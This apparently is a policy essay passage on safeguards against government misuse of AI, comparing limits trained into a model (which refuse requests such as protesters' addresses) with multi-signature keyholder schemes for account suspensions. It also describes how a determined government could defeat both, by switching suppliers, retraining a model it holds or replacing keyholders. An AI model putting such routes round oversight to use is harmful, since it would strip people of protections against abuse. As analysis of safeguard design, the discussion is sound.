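A limit trained into an AI system can block misuse without anyone having to discover it, which few other safeguards can do. If an analyst asks for protesters' addresses, the system won't provide them. But the system can only respond to what is in the request, so it may miss a forbidden search that looks routine. And unless somebody outside the analyst's department can read the logs, nobody will know how often analysts try to make forbidden searches.

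Keyholders learn of every order that needs their signatures, and they can stop it by not signing, without needing a court date, a quorum or a brave employee. But they won't hear about an informal telephone call to the company. To cover such calls, the company would have to require the same signatures for every suspension of a political account, whatever reason its staff gave, and its engineers would have to remove any other way of cutting off access.

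Neither safeguard needs the violator's consent at the time of the violation, but a determined government can remove both beforehand. It can change suppliers, retrain a model it holds, or replace the keyholders. These steps take time and leave evidence. The dispute with Anthropic lasted months and became public before the exclusion took effect, which gave Congress a chance to object. Congress would not have had that chance if the meaning of "tracking" had been changed in secret.

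Built-in limits can't undo harm that has already happened, but shared keys can at least shorten it if keeping an order in force takes as many signatures as issuing it. If three people had to sign again every day to keep a campaign's account suspended, one person's early refusal would limit the suspension to a day or two instead of all of October.
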